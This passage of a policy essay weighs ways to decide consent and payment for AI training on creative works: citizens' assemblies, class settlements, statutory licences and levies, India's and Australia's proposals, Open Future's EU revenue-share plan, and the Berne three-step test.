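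They concede that a group decision may not be specific enough to count as consent under European data-protection law. They suggest that an assembly could set a recommended default that each person can change, or that legislators could make its decisions a legal basis for using data. The recommended default is the more modest and better idea. In copyright, it would still need a law behind it, because the EU's highest court has required that authors be individually informed before anyone infers their consent. With such a law, the scheme would resemble an extended collective licence with terms set by a random sample instead of a collecting society's board. That would reduce the risk of capture, but a novelist who never hears of the scheme would be no better informed.

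As with a collecting society, an assembly's refusal is easier to defend than its consent. If the imaginary panel refuses the start-up, a user who wants her pictures in the model can still upload them herself.

A class settlement like *Bartz* raises less of a problem because class members give up only the right to sue over a past wrong, in return for a payment most of them would never have won alone. That is a real loss, but it is limited and a judge has put a value on it. Chin objected to the Google Books settlement because the lawyers were also giving away class members' rights over future uses of their work.

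An assembly wouldn't need a new law if it worked within an organisation that people had already joined. A writers' society with 100,000 members could choose 150 of them by lot, pay them for a few weekends and let them set the conditions for an AI licence, which everyone in the society could then individually accept or decline. That would cost far less than a lawsuit and gather more considered opinions than an emailed survey.

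### Who chooses the lawyers, the experts and the question?

In a class action, the lawyers often find the plaintiffs. A judge appoints the lawyers, and the class never votes. If several firms have filed similar suits, the company being sued can settle with whichever asks for least. Judge Alsup reduced this danger in *Bartz* by certifying a class and appointing its lawyers before there was a settlement, so they could credibly threaten a trial. The Google Books class existed only to settle. Neither judge could rewrite the deal, and the power to reject one is useful mainly to a judge who has time to read the objections.

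An assembly's organiser has even more influence, because members start out knowing little and learn from the people the organiser invites. Kyi and colleagues want a regulator or an independent charity in charge, and cite research finding that members aren't easily manipulated by elite framing. But in their scenario, the start-up and the platforms make their case in person, and the other speakers are lawyers and engineers, with no photographer or illustrators' group. Contributors' organisations should have the right to name some of the experts, and members should be able to call others.

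The wording of the request matters as much. "May this start-up buy these images?" leaves out whether platforms should sell users' images at all, and whether the users should get the money. A company that submits the request chooses the narrow question and when to ask it.

Under the proposal, a company that is refused can also return with a revised plan and face a new assembly. A single yes would let it train a model that nobody can untrain. If each assembly had a 10% chance of agreeing, a company that asked seven times would have a 52% chance of getting at least one yes. A waiting period of a few years after each refusal, waived if the revised plan met the previous members' objections, would prevent most of this repeated asking.

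## Can a law replace consent with guaranteed payment?

An assembly chosen by lot still has to ask someone for consent, but a legislature can remove that step by passing a law that permits AI training and requires developers to pay. Several governments have considered this, though none of the proposals below had become law by early December 2026.

### Licence, levy and unwaivable claim

A statutory licence gives the user permission directly. An Australian school can photocopy a chapter without asking the author, and it owes a fee for doing so.

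A levy is a charge on a product or on revenue, and the payer owes it whether or not anyone can show which works the payer used. Many European countries charge one on devices and storage media to compensate for private copying. Hewlett-Packard challenged such a levy in Belgium.

An unwaivable right to remuneration is a claim to payment that a creator keeps whatever she signs. EU law gives authors and performers this right when shops rent out their films or recordings, even if they have transferred the rental right to a producer. Suppose a developer owes €100 for using a book by an academic who has signed all her rights over to her publisher. Under a statutory licence alone, the publisher gets the €100. If the law also gives authors an unwaivable claim to half, the academic gets €50.

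Only a statutory licence necessarily removes creators' power to refuse. An unwaivable claim to payment can apply to voluntary deals, and a levy can exist alongside a right to refuse. A law can also require creators to act through a collecting society. As Kluwer Copyright Blog explains, this differs from a statutory licence because the society can still refuse a developer a licence.

A developer can agree to something like a levy by contract. GPT-NL, a Dutch language model, uses only licensed material, and Wolters Kluwer's *GPT-NL respects copyright* describes this arrangement as a levy reinvented by contract. But nobody has to sign such a contract, and the large commercial developers, whose revenue would make the system worth running, would not join voluntarily.

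### India's blanket licence

In December 2025, a committee under India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade, which handles copyright policy, published a working paper proposing a mandatory licence for AI training. Developers could train on any work they had lawfully accessed, and rights holders could not withhold their works. In return, developers would pay a share of their revenue, at a rate set by a government-appointed committee.

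A single new body, made up of collecting societies and similar organisations, would collect the money. Those organisations would pay creators, including non-members who had registered their works. Bot Populi's *Who pays for the commons* objects that the proposal pays only registered rights holders and ignores everyone else who adds to the common stock of information. Someone who answered questions on a forum in 2009 would have to register her answers to collect perhaps a few rupees.

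The committee decided against an opt-out partly because small creators would seldom know how to use one. That is probably true, but omitting the opt-out doesn't help those creators, and it takes the choice away from writers who would have used it.

Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's association, dissented. It preferred a free exception that rights holders could opt out of. In February 2026 it also warned that legislating too early could displace commercial deals that were "quietly working". The Digital Creators Coalition (2026), a lobby group for the creative industries, quotes this warning with approval. Both groups want the government to leave licensing alone, though they agree on little else.

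According to the coalition, India has not moved forward since the American government, the creative industries and technology companies all objected. Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026) reported in October that a second working paper, due by February, had still not appeared. The courts have also made it harder to win support for the plan. Thyagarajan's *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users* reports that the judge in ANI's case against OpenAI disagreed with the government's paper. If training is already lawful without payment, developers have no reason to welcome a bill requiring it.

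### A share of European revenue

The most developed European plan comes from Open Future, a think tank that promotes openly shared knowledge. Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training*, published on 10 November 2026, is a response to a European Commission consultation on copyright. The Commission wants to improve creators' pay and make it easier for AI companies to get protected works. Open Future thinks individual licensing can't do both, because the deals happen between the largest developers and the largest rights holders.

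Under its plan, any company that sells access to an AI model in the EU would pay a percentage of its EU revenue from those sales into one fund, wherever it had trained the model. This addresses a weakness of Spain's abandoned licence, which a developer could have avoided by training in Texas. Research and open-source releases would be exempt until someone sold access to the model.

In exchange, rights holders could no longer reserve their rights against training on publicly available content. The plan would not cover anything behind a paywall or other access control, which owners could license as they do now. It also would not cover tools that look up live articles to answer questions.

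Collecting societies would distribute most of the fund to creators and rights holders, with a guaranteed part for authors and performers. Authors and performers could not waive their claim and could exercise it only through a society. A fixed share of the fund would go to libraries, archives, public broadcasters and open knowledge projects. That is a sensible use of money earned from forum posts and encyclopedia edits, because their authors would be expensive to find and pay.

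Open Future leaves the percentages to be decided later, but invented figures can illustrate the scale of the payments. Suppose developers sell €20 billion of model access a year in the EU, the charge is 2%, and a quarter of the fund goes to libraries and similar institutions. Creators and rights holders would share €300 million. If authors and performers were guaranteed half of that and 5 million of them claimed, they would receive an average of €30 each per year.

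What a writer gains or loses depends on what she wanted. Take someone who posts short stories on an open website:

| Her position | Under the EU exception now | Under Open Future's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Would like payment, never reserved her rights | Training is free | She can claim a share |
| Would like payment, reserved her rights | No training unless a developer buys a licence | She can claim a share |
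| Wants no training at all, reserved her rights | No training, if developers obey | Training goes ahead, unless she restricts access |

The first writer clearly gains, and the second probably does, since developers seldom offer to buy short stories. The third can refuse only by hiding her stories from ordinary readers too. A newspaper with subscribers already has a paywall, so it keeps much of its control. Fan-fiction writers, and illustrators who find clients through public portfolios, would have to give up their audience to refuse.

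Open Future says it consulted several stakeholders while developing the plan, and it names two: Mistral, a French developer of language models, and Black Forest Labs, a German maker of image generators. Mistral had called for a European content levy earlier in the year. Both companies would swap an uncertain legal risk for a predictable cost, and their bigger American competitors would have to pay too. Open Future says the proposal is its own, and it is fine to consult the companies that would pay, but the creators' side should have at least as much influence over the percentage.

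### The European Parliament prefers voluntary deals

The European Parliament adopted a resolution on AI and copyright on 10 March 2026 by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions. It isn't law, and only the Commission can propose EU legislation, but it shows what a large majority of members would support. According to Parliament's official summary, *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), members asked the Commission to help set up voluntary collective licences for each sector, open to individual creators and small firms. They said developers must respect a rights holder's refusal.

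Members also opposed any framework that would give developers a global training licence for a flat-rate payment. Open Future's charge rises with revenue, so it isn't exactly what they rejected. But it would end the power to refuse training on anything on the open web, which is hard to reconcile with the resolution.

For training that has already happened, members were more willing to accept money without consent. They asked the Commission to look for a way to pay for past uses immediately, fairly and proportionately. This is reasonable, since refusing consent doesn't help an author whose book has already been used to train a finished model.

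Many people never join voluntary licences. According to the Kluwer Copyright Blog, small creators often lack the time or knowledge to do so, which leaves developers with an incomplete catalogue and little legal certainty. The Parliament's approach is the most legitimate, but it therefore leaves most contributors unpaid.

### Australia's two models

In October 2025 Australia's attorney-general, Michelle Rowland, ruled out a text-and-data-mining exception to copyright (*Albanese Government to ensure Australia is prepared for future copyright challenges*). In July 2026 the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, promised that "not everything produced in Australia is up for grabs" (Manfredi 2026, *Australia vs. AI*). Two months later an independent senator, David Pocock, tabled confidential consultation documents that looked very different from these public statements.

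Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026) describes two models. In the first, a developer that had signed deals with enough rights holders could train on any other Australian material its creators hadn't "digitally protected". In the second, which is close to an extended collective licence, developers would sign with collecting societies and similar organisations, whose licences would also cover non-members in the same industry. Creators who wanted to stay out would again have to protect their work digitally.

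The first model doesn't guarantee payment. A developer might reach the threshold by signing with a few record companies and publishers, and could then train on a self-published poet's work without asking or paying her. The News Media Alliance (2026), in a letter signed by rights holders' groups from several countries, mentions a variant in which developers would get the same protection by paying into a fund. The poet might receive some of that money if the fund had a way to find her.

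The shadow attorney-general, Michaelia Cash, called the plan a text-and-data-mining exception "with an opt-out bolted on". The News Media Alliance objects in its letter that opt-outs rely on burdensome registries or on signals that don't work. All 23 members of a British coalition signed another letter against the opt-out, according to the Creators' Rights Alliance's *Alliance members write joint letter to the Australian Government* (2026). Large rights holders have the most to lose because they can already sell licences, but they aren't the only ones who object. Most of the Australian authors and illustrators who answered the small 2024 survey would have refused at any price, so a default that treats silence as consent looks risky for them.

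Stanciuc (2026), in *Australia AI copyright fight*, reports that firms including Anthropic were offering billions of dollars of data-centre investment while seeking a change in the law. An OpenAI executive reportedly said the company wasn't ready to discuss training in Australia until the copyright problem was solved. Anthropic has described what it understood the government to be considering as close to "a form of statutory authorisation with conditions attached", according to The Point's *AI copyright carve-out would be a massive own goal for Australia* (2026). A legislature that is trying to secure an investment is in an awkward position to decide what the investor should pay third parties, even though governments often bargain with investors and jobs are a legitimate goal. Dean Ormston, who runs the music society APRA AMCOS, said his organisation would like AI training to happen in Australia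 under licence, and invited the companies to negotiate a price.

On 24 November a parliamentary committee recommended making it "easier and fairer" for creators to be paid, with strong penalties for companies that don't comply, but it didn't explain how payment would work. Karnika Bansal (2026), in *AI is learning from creators' work*, points out that a law firm began investigating a class action four days earlier. A payment scheme would let companies train on creators' work if they paid, while plaintiffs in a class action would argue that the companies needed permission. The government is still consulting and expects to publish draft legislation in early 2027.

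### The case for charging nothing

Some people think the law should permit training without payment. Japan and Singapore already have broad exceptions of this kind. In Britain, the Tony Blair Institute argued for a free exception with an opt-out in *Rebooting Copyright* (2025). It compared a model learning from open web pages to a professional who profits from what she reads, and said that strict licensing rules would push developers to train abroad.

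Larry Ellison, the founder of Oracle, has given or pledged the institute hundreds of millions of dollars through his foundation. Oracle sells computing power to AI developers, so he has an interest in keeping AI training cheap. That interest doesn't make the institute's arguments wrong, and the groups on the other side represent industries that want to be paid.

The possibility of training abroad is a strong argument against any payment that depends on where the copying happens, but a much weaker one against Open Future's charge, which depends on where the sale happens. Comparing training with reading works for facts and ideas, which copyright has never protected. It works less well for the copies themselves, and a human reader can't answer millions of people at once. The best practical argument for a free exception is that payments would be tiny. If a creator's share is €5 a year and it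 costs €4 to find her and pay her, administration uses up most of the money. But this is as much a reason to pay libraries and grant funds instead as it is to pay nobody.

### The three-step test

The Berne Convention and later treaties limit the exceptions that countries can make to copyright. An exception must pass three conditions, known as the three-step test:

1. It applies only in certain special cases.
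2. It doesn't conflict with the normal exploitation of the work.
3. It doesn't unreasonably prejudice the author's legitimate interests.

In 2000 a World Trade Organization panel applied a version of the test to an American law that let most bars and restaurants, and many shops, play broadcast music without paying. The panel found that the law failed. Kluwer Copyright Blog draws on the panel's reading, which requires an exception to be clearly defined and narrow. A licence to train on practically every work in existence has a well-defined purpose but is otherwise broad. But private-copying exceptions also cover huge numbers of works and are still allowed, so careful drafting might get a training licence past the first step.

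Whether a licence passes the second step depends on what it covers. One novel earns so little as part of a training set that free copying for training hardly affects its ordinary sales. But licensing for training is becoming a normal business for owners of big archives. Kluwer Copyright Blog cites a count of more than 79 deals between March 2023 and February 2025. A licence that also covered a model's output would be more likely to fail, since the output can compete with the works. If the licence didn't cover output, a developer would still be liable whenever its model repeated a memorised passage.

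The third step is the hardest for a law that removes the right to refuse. Kluwer Copyright Blog cites the copyright scholar Martin Senftleben's view that fair payment can prevent unreasonable prejudice, and that even a broad exception may pass if compensation is adequate and authors can still opt out. Removing the opt-out may fail this step however much authors are paid. Szpunar's opinion doesn't support a licence without an opt-out either, because the European exception he defended lets rights holders reserve their rights.

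No court or trade panel has applied the test to an AI licence, so nobody can be certain that one would fail. A law that permitted training by default, required payment and let people refuse would have a much better chance of passing than India's plan. Developers would like it less, because they would have to check every refusal.

Breaking the treaty rules might not cost much. After losing in 2000, the United States paid $3.3 million in compensation covering three years and never changed its law.

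### Whose parliament?

A parliament has a better claim to decide for creators than a platform or a collecting society they never joined. Voters chose it, its laws apply to everyone, and courts can review them. But its right to decide does not come from consent, so a statutory licence, like a tax, must be justified some other way.

Compulsory purchase of land is the closest comparison. A government can take a house to build a road because one owner who refuses could stop the whole road, and it pays the owner a price that a court can review. That reason for compulsion doesn't apply to AI training, since a developer can leave out any one novel with little effect. The argument for compulsion is stronger where asking is impossible, as with anonymous forum posts, and weak where owners are easy to reach, as most were in the Anthropic settlement.

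A fair price would also be hard to set. A court can value a house by looking at what similar houses sold for, but a law that removes the right to refuse may eliminate the voluntary deals that would show what training rights are worth. Australia's constitution requires "just terms" when the federal parliament acquires property, so its judges could have to decide what is fair. Rod Sims, a former head of the competition regulator, has warned the government of a constitutional challenge, according to Australasian Lawyer's *Former ACCC chair urges government to rethink proposed AI copyright reforms* (2026).

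Foreign authors have no vote on such a law. The Authors Guild's *Australia May Legalize AI Training on Your Books* (2026) told the Guild's American members that the Australian change would apply to authors from anywhere. A decent defense is that a Kenyan novelist has copyright in Australia only because Australian law grants it, and countries routinely make laws about property that foreigners hold there. But she can't vote out a government that cuts her rights, and a model trained in Australia may later compete with her in Nairobi.

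A foreign author's protection comes from the treaties her government signed. Besides imposing the three-step test, they generally require a country to treat foreign authors as well as its own. The Digital Creators Coalition argues that a fund only for Australians would breach that principle in Australia's trade agreement with the United States. In 2020 the EU's highest court ruled that Ireland couldn't exclude performers from outside the European Economic Area from payments for recorded music played in public, although it left EU legislators room to set limits. But an author can't enforce a trade treaty herself. She has to persuade her government to bring a case, and few governments would do that for novelists.

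### Who speaks for creators once the law has spoken?

A parliament can order the payment, but somebody still has to set the rate and divide the money. In both the Indian and the Open Future plans, collecting societies would do much of this. Their record on distribution is mixed, and a compulsory licence removes their main reason to be careful, which is that members who dislike a voluntary licence can withdraw their rights. If the law also requires members to claim through a society, they can't collect the money themselves.

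Legislators can make up for some of this in the statute. They could fix the authors' share, as Germany has for copying income, so that publishers couldn't bargain it down. An independent tribunal could set the rate after hearing evidence from both creators and developers. Non-members could elect some of the societies' board members, since their works would earn part of the money. The law could also make developers report which collections they trained on, which would give the societies a better basis for dividing the money than last year's royalties.

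The licence could expire after five years unless parliament renewed it. Creators would then know what the scheme had paid them before the next vote, and if parliament refused to renew it, their newer work could still be kept out of later models.
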